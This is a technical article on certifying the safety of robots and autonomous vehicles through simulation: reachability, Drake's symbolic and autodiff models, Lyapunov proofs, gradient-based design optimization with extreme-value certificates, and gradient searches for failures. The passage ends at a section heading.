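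One run then covers a ball of starting states. Suppose K = 1.2, γ = 0.1 per second, and the ball's radius is 0.5 m. After ten seconds, every trajectory from the ball is within 1.2 · e · 0.5 ≈ 1.6 m of the simulated one. If this region overlaps an unsafe area, smaller balls give a tighter result but require more runs. To handle switches, DryVR works through the graph in order and uses the states reachable at the end of one mode as the starting set for the next. Fan and colleagues report that DryVR verified or found counterexamples for all their automotive benchmarks, including lane merging and emergency braking, within a few minutes.

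The result is sound if the learned constants are correct, but runs can only support the constants statistically. The guarantee is "probably approximately correct", which means that, with a chosen confidence, the line holds for all but a small fraction of trajectories drawn the same way as the training runs. (Dawson's certification of robot designs also estimates a sensitivity from samples, using extreme-value statistics.) In dozens of experiments, Fan and colleagues found that 15 to 20 runs typically gave constants that worked for nearly 100% of simulations. This is encouraging for those vehicles, but 20 runs prove little by themselves. Even if 20 fresh, independent tests all respected the line, the violation rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

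Verse, a successor to DryVR, removes some of the manual work. The engineer writes the decision logic in Python, and Verse analyses that code to find which mode switches are possible from each set of states, while the dynamics can stay in a closed simulator. This division suits vehicles, because much of the branching that complicates white-box analysis is in the decision code. But in a walking robot, the physics branches too. If a foot lands on the edge of a step in one run and misses it in another that started a millimetre away, the two trajectories can separate almost at once, and no moderate K and γ will bound the separation. A few dozen training runs could easily contain no such pair.

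## Drake: a simulator built to expose its equations

Verse exposes only the decision code, while Drake, a robotics toolbox in C++ and Python, also exposes the dynamics. The Robot Locomotion Group at MIT started the project, and the Toyota Research Institute now leads its core development. Drake's *Model-Based Design and Verification for Robotics* says that most robot simulators "function like a black box: commands go in, sensors come out". The developers want Drake to simulate friction, contact and aerodynamics while also exposing the structure of the governing equations, such as sparsity, gradients and polynomial form. According to Drake's *Modeling Dynamical Systems*, this structure may bring only modest benefits for simulation, but it matters much more to the algorithms that analyse a robot or design its controller.

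A Drake model is a block diagram. Each block has inputs, outputs and possibly a state, and engineers connect small blocks (a motor, an arm, a controller) into larger ones. A block's calculations depend only on the time, state, inputs and parameters, which Drake stores in a data structure called the context. Given the same context, a block should always return the same result, so an analysis tool can treat the block as a mathematical function.

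### One piece of code, three kinds of number

Drake gets at the operations by overloading. The engineer writes a block once for an unspecified number type T, and Drake can then run it with different types in place of T. One of Drake's tutorials uses the system dx/dt = −x + x³, whose code amounts to this:

```
def rate(x):
  return -x + x**3
```

| Type in Drake | Input | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
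| `double`, an ordinary number | 0.9 | −0.171 |
| `AutoDiffXd`, a number with derivatives | 0.9, derivative 1 | −0.171, derivative 1.43 |
| `Expression`, a symbol | x | −x + x³ |

To compute a trajectory, Drake's numerical integrator calls the function repeatedly with ordinary numbers, moving the state forward in time. In Drake's *Authoring Leaf Systems*, a run that starts at x = 0.9 reaches about 0.038 after four seconds.

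Drake can compute a linear model of a system using forward-mode automatic differentiation, in which each number carries its derivatives. Drake's *Basics of Automatic Differentiation* uses the example of a block with state x and input u, whose next state is x + 2u and whose output is 3x + 4u. One pass returns the derivatives 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are all the coefficients of the linear model.

The integrator can also run on these numbers, which gives the derivative of a whole rollout. For dx/dt = −x, the derivative of the state after 0.3 seconds with respect to the starting state is e^(−0.3) ≈ 0.7408182207, and Drake returns 0.7408182213. The difference is far too large to be rounding error and almost certainly comes from the integrator, which solves the differential equation only approximately.

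Engineers can also differentiate with respect to physical parameters. Drake's class for robots made of connected bodies, MultibodyPlant, implements the standard equation of motion

M(q)·dv/dt + C(q, v)·v = τ

where q holds the positions, v the velocities and τ the forces, including gravity and contact. M is the mass matrix, and the C term covers effects of motion such as centrifugal force. Drake's *MultibodyPlant Class Template Reference* shows how to give one body's mass a derivative of 1 and then compute M. Each entry of M then carries its own derivative with respect to that mass. For a pendulum with a point mass m on a light rod of length l, M is the single number ml², and its derivative is l².

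Symbols give formulas. A Drake tool called the symbolic inspector puts a variable in every numerical slot of the context, so that the block's calculations return expressions. Drake's *SystemSymbolicInspector Class Reference* lists tests that the tool can then perform, such as whether the equations depend on time and whether the dynamics are affine (linear plus a constant). Another test finds sparsity by checking whether an input can affect an output. It returns true if the input "is or might possibly be" part of the output's formula, so it may report a dependence that doesn't exist. A solver that splits a problem into independent parts can tolerate that error, whereas a missed dependence could make its answer wrong. (The Julia library Symbolics.jl offers a similar function, which Symbolics.jl's *Structure and Sparsity Detection* describes.)

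Drake uses symbolic expressions even when the engineer hasn't requested a formula. When an engineer connects blocks, Drake checks for algebraic loops, in which an output depends on itself at the same instant. Unless the engineer has declared what each output depends on, Drake tries to infer this by converting the blocks to symbolic form. The developers note that declaring the dependencies can dramatically speed up the construction of some diagrams, so the conversion can be slow.

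### From the formula to a proof

The system dx/dt = −x + x³ has equilibria at −1, 0 and 1. If x is the tilt of a balancing machine, in suitable units, the safety question is which tilts the machine recovers from.

A standard way to answer this is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory in some region. Take V = x². By the chain rule,

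dV/dt = 2x·(−x + x³) = −2x² + 2x⁴

To show that V falls wherever V is below some level ρ, the engineer looks for a multiplier λ(x), a polynomial that is never negative, such that for every x

−dV/dt − λ(x)·(ρ − V) ≥ 0

Inside the region, ρ − V is positive, so the condition forces −dV/dt to be at least as large as a non-negative number. Outside the region ρ − V is negative, so V is allowed to rise there. With λ = 2x², the left side becomes

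2x² − 2x⁴ − 2x²(ρ − x²) = 2x²(1 − ρ)

This is non-negative for every ρ up to 1. If the machine starts at x₀ with |x₀| below 1, the inequality with ρ = x₀² gives dV/dt ≤ −2(1 − ρ)V inside the region, so V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2(1−ρ)t) and x converges to zero. For x₀ = 0.9, this guarantees that |x| is at most 0.42 after four seconds. The simulated value was 0.038, so the guaranteed rate is loose. The region can't be any larger, because a machine that starts at x = 1 stays there.

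A computer search can find the multiplier. Suppose the engineer allows any λ = ax² with a ≥ 0. The left side of the condition is then (2 − aρ)x² + (a − 2)x⁴. The x² term dominates near zero and the x⁴ term dominates far from zero, so both coefficients must be non-negative. This requires a ≥ 2 and ρ ≤ 2/a, so the largest possible ρ is 1, at a = 2.

It is hard to check directly that a polynomial in several variables is never negative. A solver instead tries to write it as a sum of squares of other polynomials, which can't be negative. It writes the polynomial as mᵀQm, where m is a list of products such as 1, x, y and xy, and Q is a symmetric matrix. Matching coefficients gives linear equations for the entries of Q. If some solution Q is positive semidefinite, meaning that mᵀQm is nonnegative for every vector m, the polynomial is a sum of squares. Finding such a Q is a convex optimization problem,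 for which reliable solvers exist.

The method needs much more computation as the number of variables grows. For a six-joint arm with twelve state variables and an expression of degree six, m has 455 entries and Q has more than 100,000 distinct entries. Sparsity can reduce these numbers a lot. A failed search doesn't mean that the robot is unsafe, because some non-negative polynomials aren't sums of squares, and a different V might have worked.

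Robot equations usually contain sines and cosines, so they aren't polynomials. An engineer who has the formula can often make them polynomial by replacing sin θ and cos θ with new variables, s and c, and adding the constraint s² + c² = 1. The rates of change of s and c are then c·ω and −s·ω, where ω is the rate at which θ changes.

### Why runs and gradients are not enough

In this example, a single run is quite good evidence. A trajectory from 0.9 towards zero passes through every value in between, and a machine that starts at one of those values follows the same path from there. But this argument relies on knowing that the equation has no jumps and doesn't depend on time, and it works only in one dimension. With two state variables, simulated trajectories can pass on either side of a small region from which the system never returns to zero.

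An engineer can learn even less about the size of the safe region from a gradient. At x = 0 the derivative of −x + x³ is −1, so the local linear model is dx/dt = −x, which converges to zero from any starting point. From x = 2, however, the true system diverges to infinity in less than 0.15 seconds. The system dx/dt = −x + 100x³ has the same derivative at zero but returns to zero only if |x| starts below 0.1. The gradient therefore shows that some region around zero is safe, but that region could be arbitrarily small.

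Bounds cover whole regions, but they depend on how the programmer wrote the code. Interval arithmetic on −x + x³ for x in [0.1, 0.9] returns [−0.899, 0.629], which is too wide to show whether x rises or falls. As with the two identical cars, the method treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated. An engineer who has the formula can factor it into −x(1 − x²). Interval arithmetic then returns [−0.891, −0.019], which proves that x falls throughout the range.

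The Lyapunov proof applies to the differential equation, however, which a simulator only approximates. A simulator that uses Euler's method with time step h computes the next state as x + h(−x + x³). With h = 3 seconds, the state moves from 0.1 to −0.197, farther from zero, although the differential equation's solution starting at 0.1 converges to zero. Nobody would choose such a coarse step for this system, but the example shows that a proof about the equation doesn't automatically cover the rollouts.

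### What runs on symbols and what does not

A block written in ordinary Python runs only with plain numbers. To support the other two number types, an engineer has to derive the block from a template and add a method that copies its settings into the converted version, which takes a few extra lines per block. In C++, a suitably written block supports all of Drake's standard number types by default, but its programmer can switch some off, as Drake's *SystemScalarConverter Class Reference* explains. Drake includes a ready-made switch for blocks that can't handle symbols.

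| Part of a model | Plain numbers | With derivatives | Symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block in ordinary Python | yes | no | no |
| Block written for type T | yes | yes | yes, if it avoids ordinary branches |
| Connected bodies in continuous time, without contact | yes | yes | yes |
| Connected bodies in discrete time | yes | yes, including many cases of contact | no |

Symbols have no values, so branches cause the same trouble as under `jax.jit`, and code with an ordinary `if` usually won't compile for symbols. In `stop`, the programmer can write `if_then_else(v > 10.5, 0.8 * b, b)` instead. The resulting formula keeps both cases, so a proof has to treat speeds above and below 10.5 m/s separately. Drake's *double_overloads.h File Reference* lists a version of `if_then_else` for plain numbers, so the same line also works with them.

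A programmer can still use an explicit cast to force a symbolic comparison to be true or false. The formula might then contain only one side of the branch, as in the trace of `stop` that left out brake fade, and the inspector could miss a dependence. Drake's developers describe this as unlikely but possible.

The inspector can't reliably analyse blocks that contain data other than lists of numbers, such as a stored path for the robot to follow. Drake's developers chose not to have it report a block's properties for one particular value of that data. An input might affect an output in some modes but not in the one tested, and users would then overstate the sparsity.

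Lookup tables are hard for a similar reason. Suppose a motor's torque comes from a table with 50 speed ranges. If the speed is a number with derivatives, the program can use its value to find the right range and return the slope there, but if the speed is a symbol, it has no value to look up, so the formula needs all 50 cases. A table over speed and temperature, with 50 ranges each, needs 2,500 cases.

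Contact is the most serious gap for robotics. Drake's *Discrete Models for Simulation* recommends simulating in fixed time steps, because this is fast and robust, and names SAP as the preferred solver. SAP finds the contact forces by solving a convex optimization problem at each step. Such a solver typically repeats a calculation until the error falls below a threshold, which it cannot check when the error is a symbolic expression instead of a number.

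In Drake's *Unit tests support matrix for discrete MultibodyPlant models*, a code review from around 2024, a developer found that discrete updates with symbolic variables always ended in an error, even for a model without collision shapes. Newer versions may have changed some of these cases. A Stack Overflow answer by zliu notes that derivatives work in many MultibodyPlant contact cases where symbolic expressions don't. So the simulation mode that Drake recommends for robots that touch things is also the one with the least symbolic support. A sum-of-squares proof about a walking robot has to start from a different model, such as separate equations for each combination of feet on the ground.

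Some settings also affect derivatives. By default, a discrete-time plant stores a snapshot of its latest forces to speed up simulation. The snapshot isn't an ordinary list of numbers, so features such as linearization may not work until the engineer turns this setting off.

A derivative can also be correct for the program but useless for the robot. Drake's discrete models use only the coefficient of sliding friction and ignore the coefficient of static friction, which determines how hard one must push a resting object before it slides. The derivative of any rollout with respect to static friction is therefore zero. An engineer who didn't know this could conclude that static friction has no effect on safety.

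### When formulas get too large

Even where symbolic expressions work, they are usually practical for only one evaluation of the equations, not a whole rollout. In the Euler's method example, the state after one step is x + h(−x + x³), a polynomial of degree 3 in the starting value x. Each further step triples the degree, so after ten steps the degree is 59,049 and the expanded polynomial has 29,525 terms. The proof above avoids this growth because it uses only the equation for dx/dt, which stays the same size however long the rollout is.

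Repeated differentiation also makes formulas grow. *Higher-Order Automatic Differentiation Using Symbolic Differential Algebra* (Zhang, 2025) combines symbols with a technique from particle accelerator physics that replaces each number with a truncated Taylor series, a polynomial whose coefficients contain the derivatives up to a chosen order. As in Drake, the programmer writes a function once for a type T. Evaluating the function at a numeric point gives numeric coefficients, while evaluating it at a symbolic point gives formulas for the coefficients that hold at every valid point.

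Zhang's test function 1/r, where r = √(x² + y² + z²), shows the difference. At the point (1, 1, 1), the numerical version returns 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the coefficient of the second derivative with respect to x. The formula shows that this coefficient is exactly zero there but not at most other points. An engineer who had only the number could not tell whether it was rounding error or a real dependence, or whether the coefficient would be zero elsewhere.

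Zhang counted the terms needed to write out all the derivatives of each order, first using only x, y and z, and then with r as an additional symbol:

| Order | Number of derivatives | Terms in x, y, z | Terms in x, y, z, r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 190 | 19 |
| 5 | 21 | 1,149 | 69 |

Naming the repeated expression removes about 94% of the terms at order five. Zhang then turns the formulas into ordinary code, which computes higher-order derivatives much faster than direct automatic differentiation.

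Code generators for robot dynamics reduce repetition in a similar way. CasADi, a tool for optimization and control, stores a function as a graph in which many expressions can share one intermediate result. It can differentiate the graph and write it out as C code. Like Drake, Pinocchio, a library for the dynamics of connected bodies, is generic in its number type, and it can run on CasADi's symbols. RobCoGen generates code specialized to a robot from a description of its links and joints.

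These tools are built mainly for speed, which matters for a controller that recalculates the robot's dynamics hundreds of times a second. But a compact graph isn't necessarily convenient for a proof. A sum-of-squares solver works with the coefficients of polynomials, and expanding the graph to get them can bring back all the repetition that the graph avoided. An engineer can limit this expansion by keeping some intermediate results as extra variables with their own constraints, but that gives the solver a problem with more variables.

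### Contracts for blocks

Drake exposes what each block computes, but the engineer must still specify what each block should guarantee. *∂CBDs* (Beckers, Drgoňa and Nghiem, 2026) adds these requirements, as assume-guarantee contracts, to block diagrams that support automatic differentiation. A contract consists of a set of allowed inputs and a set of acceptable input-output pairs, and a block satisfies it if every allowed input leads to an acceptable pair. If each block satisfies its contract, and its guarantees imply the assumptions of the blocks it feeds, the guarantees hold for the whole diagram. An engineer can therefore verify a large system one block at a time.

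Their framework also has residual contracts, which are easier to use in training. A residual is a function of a run's states, inputs and outputs that must not be positive. It is differentiable, except perhaps at isolated kinks, so an engineer can add a penalty for positive residuals to the cost J and have an optimizer adjust the controller to reduce J.

Beckers and colleagues state that a residual contract generally certifies only the run on which the engineer evaluates it. For dx/dt = −x + x³, a natural residual is dV/dt = −2x² + 2x⁴, with V = x². It stays negative along the whole run from x = 0.9, so that run passes, but this doesn't certify a run starting at x = 1.1, where V rises.

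The exception is a residual that depends only on the design and guarantees the required behaviour for every allowed run. For example, the system dx/dt = −kx with V = x² has dV/dt = −2kx². The residual −k is negative whenever k is positive, and this one check shows that V decreases from every nonzero start. Someone must first derive the formula for dV/dt to know that checking k is enough.

The framework currently assumes that diagrams have no algebraic loops and that time, rather than events, drives their dynamics. To differentiate a diagram, it unrolls feedback loops over a finite number of steps and can replace mode switches with smooth approximations. A gradient from the smoothed diagram can still help improve a controller, but a contract proved for the smoothed diagram would not automatically hold for the original.

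## Optimizing and certifying a robot design through a differentiable simulator

Drake's proofs start from equations that a solver can manipulate, but the framework that Dawson and Chuchu Fan published in 2022 needs only a simulator and a cost function written in a language such as JAX that supports automatic differentiation. An optimizer uses the gradients to improve a design. A statistical analysis of many rollouts, which Dawson and Fan call certification, then estimates how badly the finished design can perform.

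The framework divides a design problem into five parts: the design parameters θ, the environment parameters φ, the simulator S, the cost J and a set of constraints on θ, such as keeping a sensor inside the room. θ consists of n continuous numbers. φ is random, and the engineer needs a way to draw independent samples of it but not a formula for its distribution.

The constraints can't involve φ. Whether a robot hits a wall depends on the noise, so "no collisions" can't be a constraint, and the engineer has to add a penalty for collisions to J instead. The optimizer can then choose a design that occasionally collides if its average J is good enough.

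S must be deterministic, with all randomness entering through φ. If the simulator drew its own noise, a change in J could come from the design or from the noise. Suppose the cost is (θ + φ)², with φ drawn from a standard normal distribution. The mean cost differs by 0.02 between θ = 1 and θ = 1.01. If the engineer compares one run of each design with fresh noise, the measured difference has a standard deviation of about 3.5, which hides the effect. With the same φ in both runs, the standard deviation is 0.02. Fixing φ also makes the cost an ordinary function of θ, which automatic differentiation can handle, and lets the engineer replay a bad run exactly.

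### Penalizing variance

The optimizer minimizes

mean of J + λ · variance of J

over the distribution of φ, using N sampled settings to estimate both terms. Dawson and Fan include the variance because the mean alone can favour a design that does brilliantly in some conditions and terribly in others. Suppose design A costs 1 in 99% of runs and 10 in the rest, while design B always costs 1.15. A has the lower mean, 1.09, but a variance of 0.80. With λ = 0.1, A scores 1.17 and B scores 1.15, so the optimizer prefers B.

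The gradient of this objective is a weighted sum of the gradients of the individual runs. The weight of run i is approximately (1 + 2λ(Jᵢ − J̄))/N, where J̄ is the average cost. With λ = 0.1, a run whose cost is 5 above average gets twice the weight of an average run, and one whose cost is 5 below average gets zero weight. Runs with even lower costs get negative weights, which push the optimizer to increase their cost, so the penalty is a fairly crude safety tool. Its effect also depends on the scale of J, since doubling every cost doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

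Dawson and Fan justify the penalty with Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of a cost at least t above the mean by Var/(Var + t²). For t = 3, reducing the variance from 1 to 0.25 lowers this bound from 10% to 2.7%. They more tentatively connect variance to the sensitivity of J to φ. The inequality they cite shows that low sensitivity implies low variance, but a designer would need to know that low variance implies low sensitivity.

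Estimating the gradient by two-sided finite differences takes 2nN simulation runs per optimization step for n parameters and N samples. With 512 samples, that is 6,144 runs for a design with 6 parameters and 464,896 for one with 454. Reverse mode needs one forward and one backward pass per sample, which is roughly the work of 1,500 runs for either design.

### Placing two beacons

In the first experiment, a ground robot has to pass between two obstacles to reach a goal. It measures its heading and its distance from two beacons. An extended Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that combines noisy measurements with a motion model, estimates the robot's position. The robot plans a path from this estimate, and a feedback controller follows the path. θ consists of the beacons' coordinates and two controller gains (six numbers in total). φ consists of the starting state and the noise in the motion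 and measurements over 60 time steps (363 numbers, all Gaussian). The cost penalizes estimation errors, distance from the goal and closeness to obstacles.

Tuning each subsystem separately would miss how they interact. Moving a beacon changes the robot's measurements, which changes its position estimate, its steering and the place where it takes its next measurement. Reverse-mode differentiation works back through this chain to compute how each beacon coordinate affects the final cost.

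Optimization took 3 minutes 34 seconds on a laptop, with N = 512 and λ = 0.1, and improved performance by a factor of 8.4. With the initial layout, the robot accumulated estimation error and drifted. The optimizer moved the beacons off to the side, which makes sense because the simulated sensor returns the squared distance to a beacon. The derivative of the squared distance with respect to the robot's sideways position y is 2(y − y_b), where y_b is the beacon's sideways position. This derivative is zero for a beacon straight ahead, so the measurement contains almost no information about sideways drift.

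Dawson and Fan then tested both designs on a Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot. The robot stopped about 10 cm from the target with the initial design and within 5 cm with the optimized one, without any retuning. Software computed the range readings from the robot's wheel and laser data, with no physical beacons, so the test supports the layout but doesn't check the assumed beacon noise.

### Pushing a box

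The second experiment has two robots push a box to a target pose (position and orientation). A neural network plans a curved path for each robot, and a controller tracks it. Almost all of the 454 design parameters are network weights. φ has 13 entries: three friction coefficients, the mass of the box, the target pose and the robots' starting poses. φ includes the target because the designer doesn't know it in advance, even though it isn't random in the way that sensor noise is. Sampling many targets produces a network that works for whichever one the user picks later.

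To get usable derivatives, Dawson and Fan modelled contact with stiff springs and let friction grow gradually with sliding speed, reaching its full value at 0.3 m/s.

Optimization took 45 minutes 32 seconds and improved performance by 44%. The objective being minimized is the squared position error in metres plus the squared angle error in radians. It averaged 0.0964 for the optimized design, compared with about 0.37 if the box were left where it started. A value of 0.0964 corresponds to an error of 31 cm if it is all in position, or 18° if it is all in angle, so the strategy clearly works but isn't precise. Two Turtlebots then used the network to push a real box tracked by an overhead camera, again without retuning.

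### How much the exact gradients helped

Dawson and Fan solved both problems again with finite differences, and also with the variance penalty switched off:

| | Beacons | Box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design parameters | 6 | 454 |
| Extra runs per step, finite differences | 6,144 | 464,896 |
| Time with automatic differentiation | 32% less | nearly 19 times faster |
| Design from exact gradients | lower mean cost and variance | about the same |
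| Effect of the variance penalty | lower mean cost | no clear benefit |

At this ratio, the box problem would have taken about 14 hours with finite differences. The speedup is still much smaller than the roughly 300-fold difference in the number of runs (464,896 versus 1,500), probably because finite-difference runs are independent, so a computer can process many of them at once.

The variance penalty lowered the mean cost in the beacon problem, which is surprising because an optimizer that minimizes only the mean should do at least as well on that measure. Dawson and Fan suggest that the penalty smooths the objective and so makes good designs easier to find. The comparison used the same random seed throughout, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between seeds. It also leaves out guided black-box methods such as Bayesian optimization.

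### Fitting a curve to the worst runs

The certificate addresses two questions about a finished design: how high the cost can get as φ varies, and how fast it can change with φ. To answer the first, the engineer draws N settings of φ, runs the simulator on each and keeps only the highest cost. Repeating this M times gives M block maxima. According to a theorem in statistics, if the distribution of suitably rescaled maxima settles down as the blocks get longer, it must approach a generalized extreme value distribution:

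Pr(maximum ≤ z) = exp(−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

Here μ sets the location, σ the spread and ξ the shape. The expression in square brackets must be positive, so if ξ is negative, z must stay below μ − σ/ξ, where the expression reaches zero. For example, μ = 0.10 m, σ = 0.01 m and ξ = −0.2 give a limit of 0.15 m. If ξ is positive or zero, z has no upper limit, though ξ = 0 has its own formula.

Dawson and Fan use a Bayesian method to estimate a range of plausible values for each of the three parameters, then take the 97% level of each range. They report a finite maximum only if even this high value of ξ is negative. Otherwise they report the 97% level of the fitted distribution.

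For the beacon design, they analysed the largest error in the robot's estimate of its position, using 1,000 blocks of 1,000 runs. The 97% level of ξ was 0.059, so they could not conclude that the error has a limit and instead reported a high-confidence bound of 0.21 m. The error in fact has no hard limit, because Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily large.

For the second question, they sampled pairs of settings and divided the difference in cost by the distance between the settings. The sensitivity L is the largest possible value of this slope. For the box, they varied only the friction coefficients, using 500 blocks of 1,000 pairs. The 97% level of ξ was 0.118, again positive, and the estimate of L was 0.63 metres per unit of friction. At that sensitivity, changing one coefficient by 0.1 changes the error by at most about 6 cm. They fixed the mass and the target pose for this analysis, so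 the estimate covers only one of the many targets the network is meant to handle. The positive ξ may reflect real jumps in the cost, because the damping force in the simulated contact switches on abruptly.

Gradients improved the design, but the certificate comes from sampling and requires no derivatives, so a tester could produce one for a closed-source commercial simulator that runs fast enough. In the code from MIT REALM, Dawson and Fan's laboratory, the optimizer and the two robustness analyses are separate scripts. JAX helped with certification mainly by running many rollouts in parallel.

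### What the 0.21 m bound covers

The fitted distribution describes the worst of 1,000 runs, and the "high-confidence bound" of 0.21 m means that 97% of such blocks should stay below that value. A single run can still exceed it. If p is the chance that one does, then (1 − p)^1000 = 0.97, so p is about 1 in 33,000. If the fit is right, a robot that made the trip a million times would exceed the bound about 30 times.

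At this level the fitted curve adds little to the data. A tester could estimate a similar figure by sorting the 1,000 block maxima and finding the value that only 30 of them exceed. The 3/N rule gives a stronger result without extreme-value theory. With 95% confidence, the chance that a run exceeds the largest error in all million runs is at most about 3 in a million.

Extreme-value theory is useful mainly for extrapolating further, and there the answer depends heavily on ξ. This table gives the 97% level for the worst of a number of runs, as a distance above μ in multiples of σ, where μ and σ come from blocks of 1,000:

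| Shape ξ | 1,000 runs | 1 million runs | 1 billion runs | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.059 | 3.2 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 16.9 |
| 0 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 17.3 | none |
| 0.059 | 3.9 | 14.4 | 30.1 | none |

The three curves are close together for 1,000 runs but differ by a factor of almost three for a billion.

Extrapolation of this kind has gone badly wrong outside robotics. Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, discuss the December 1999 rainfall in Venezuela that caused landslides and killed an estimated 30,000 people. An earlier fit to annual maxima up to 1998 implied that such an event would occur about once in 18 million years, although more sophisticated models gave much more reasonable estimates.

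Even a negative ξ doesn't prove that a maximum exists, because the best-fitting shape for finite blocks differs from the one in the theorem. A normal distribution has no upper limit, but a formula from Belzile and Davison gives ξ ≈ −0.08 for blocks of 1,000, so the fitted curve ends about 6.7 standard deviations above the mean. The error is harmless here, since only about one draw in 100 billion exceeds that value.

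A tester can at least check whether the blocks are long enough. If the fitted distribution is right, doubling the block length should leave ξ unchanged and multiply σ by 2^ξ. *How long should a block be?* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) turns this into a statistical test. On daily wind gusts from a Californian weather station, the test ruled out blocks shorter than four days, and one-day blocks would have greatly exaggerated the likely 50-year maximum. With a simulator, the tester can regroup the existing runs.

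Dawson and Fan checked their fits with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which compare the fitted curve with the observed maxima, and concluded that the analysis was sound in both cases. This is a much weaker claim than saying the analysis is never wrong. The tests are most sensitive in the middle of a distribution, and a significant result means only that the 97% curve is conservative somewhere. For the box, the observed curve went slightly outside the estimated bounds in places.

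### Rare events and the wrong distribution

A test of fit can't reveal a failure that never occurred in the sample. Suppose one setting in ten million makes the robot clip an obstacle. A million runs have a 90% chance of containing no such setting, in which case the curve is fitted only to ordinary runs. Dawson and Fan acknowledge that their method needs many samples to capture rare events.

CLEVER, an earlier method introduced by Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, had a related problem. It estimates a network's greatest sensitivity by sampling gradients and applying extreme-value theory. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a counterexample in which the network first rounds its inputs to a few hundred levels. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER treats a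 sensitive network as constant. Goodfellow notes that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Dawson and Fan's slopes would partly avoid the rounding problem because most pairs of points lie on different levels, but they could still miss a steep region that few pairs touch.

The certificate also depends on the distribution of φ. Suppose a large error requires a disturbance of four standard deviations, which happens about once in 32,000 draws. If the real noise has a standard deviation 20% larger than the simulated noise, that disturbance happens about once in 2,300 draws, or 14 times as often. More simulated runs don't correct this error, because they all come from the same wrong distribution. The probabilities are even harder to interpret for the box's target pose, since the designer chose that distribution to represent a user's future choices.

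### What later work has changed

Dawson and Fan suggested importance sampling for rare events. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) makes the sampling distribution depend on the system's current state. On a pendulum, the method learned to push in the direction the pendulum was already leaning, which made failures common enough to count.

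*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) puts the statistical check inside the design loop. Its procedure trains a policy on progressively harder scenarios, checks safety and performance statistically, and expands the region of conditions in which the policy may operate. For a simulated quadrotor, the verified region was 224 times as large as that of a baseline from control theory.

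Other researchers combine simulated and real trials, because a certificate from simulation alone carries over the simulator's errors. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses a small number of paired trials to correct the simulator's bias, which cut the number of hardware tests by 20–25%. But the method bounds average performance, and a robot that performs well on average can still be dangerous in the worst case.

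Two 2026 papers develop extreme-value certificates further. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) applies the same rule about the sign of ξ to all values above a high threshold instead of to block maxima. *SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) uses gradients in the certificate itself to estimate the maximum of dV/dt over a region, where V is a candidate Lyapunov function. Its samples move up the gradient of dV/dt, with added noise so that they keep exploring. If the maximum is negative, and a separate analysis covers the area close to the target, every trajectory in the region converges to the target.

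Zanotta and colleagues also prove that ξ is negative instead of inferring it from the data. For n state variables and a rounded peak, ξ = −2/n. The proof assumes that the peak is isolated and that the sampling has reached its long-run distribution. A finite run can't establish the second assumption, so they call the result a "conditional statistical certificate". On a two-variable system, the method certified 83% of the true safe region, while a sum-of-squares proof certified 95%.

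They also applied it to a system with 500 variables in under ten minutes, a size at which sum-of-squares methods fail. But that system was linear, so an engineer could check its stability exactly from the eigenvalues of its matrix. With n = 500, ξ is also only −0.004, which puts the upper limit 250σ above μ, and a tiny error in ξ would move that limit a long way.

Tools with guaranteed bounds, such as immrax, don't need to extrapolate. Gradients can also help a tester find failures. *RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) uses them to look for settings of φ that make a design fail.

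## RADIUM: finding failures by following gradients

The simplest gradient search for failures starts from an ordinary disturbance, such as a light gust, and repeatedly shifts it in the direction that raises J fastest. Reverse mode computes this direction for every entry of φ at once. The search ends at a single bad case. RADIUM instead collects many different failures and uses them all together to repair the robot's policy, the function that turns its observations into actions.

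### Turning a requirement into a smooth number

Both kinds of search need a cost J with useful derivatives, and minus the robustness can supply one. In signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic common in robotics, this margin follows from a few simple rules:

- A comparison such as "distance > 1 m" has the margin (distance − 1).
- "A and B" has the smaller of the two margins, and "A or B" has the larger.
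- "Always A" has the smallest margin over time, and "eventually A" has the largest.

Suppose a drone must always stay more than 1 m from a wall, and its distances at three time steps are 1.5, 1.1 and 1.8 m. The margins are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8 m, so the robustness, which is the smallest margin, is 0.1 m. Its derivative is 1 with respect to the second margin and 0 with respect to the others. An optimizer using this derivative therefore responds only to the closest approach, and the derivative jumps whenever a different time step becomes the closest.

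Dawson and Fan (2022), in *Robust Counterexample-guided Optimization for Planning from Differentiable Temporal Logic*, replace the minimum with a smooth one:

−(1/k) · ln(e^(−k·x₁) + e^(−k·x₂) + …)

The number k sets the sharpness of the smooth minimum. For k = 10, the exponentials of the three margins add up to 0.375, and the smooth minimum is 0.098, while the exact minimum is 0.1. Its derivatives with respect to the three margins are 0.018, 0.981 and 0.001, so the other time steps now have a little influence.

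The smooth minimum is never above the true minimum, so it can only understate the margin of an "always" requirement. The smooth maximum, which "eventually" requirements use, can overstate the margin. For example, if a satellite has to come within 0.1 m of a target but stays 0.15 m away for three time steps, the margin at every step is −0.05. The smooth maximum with k = 10 is +0.06, which wrongly indicates success. An engineer can avoid this error by recomputing the final margin with the exact minimum and maximum.

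*STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) also describes a smooth minimum that takes a weighted average of the margins. For the drone it gives 0.108, so here the error for the "always" requirement is in the unsafe direction. The paper notes that sound approximations exist and that its library can support them. The library runs in JAX and PyTorch and evaluates all time steps in parallel, which makes long trajectories faster to differentiate. It can also differentiate with respect to the time limits in a requirement, such as a deadline.

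### Planning against counterexamples

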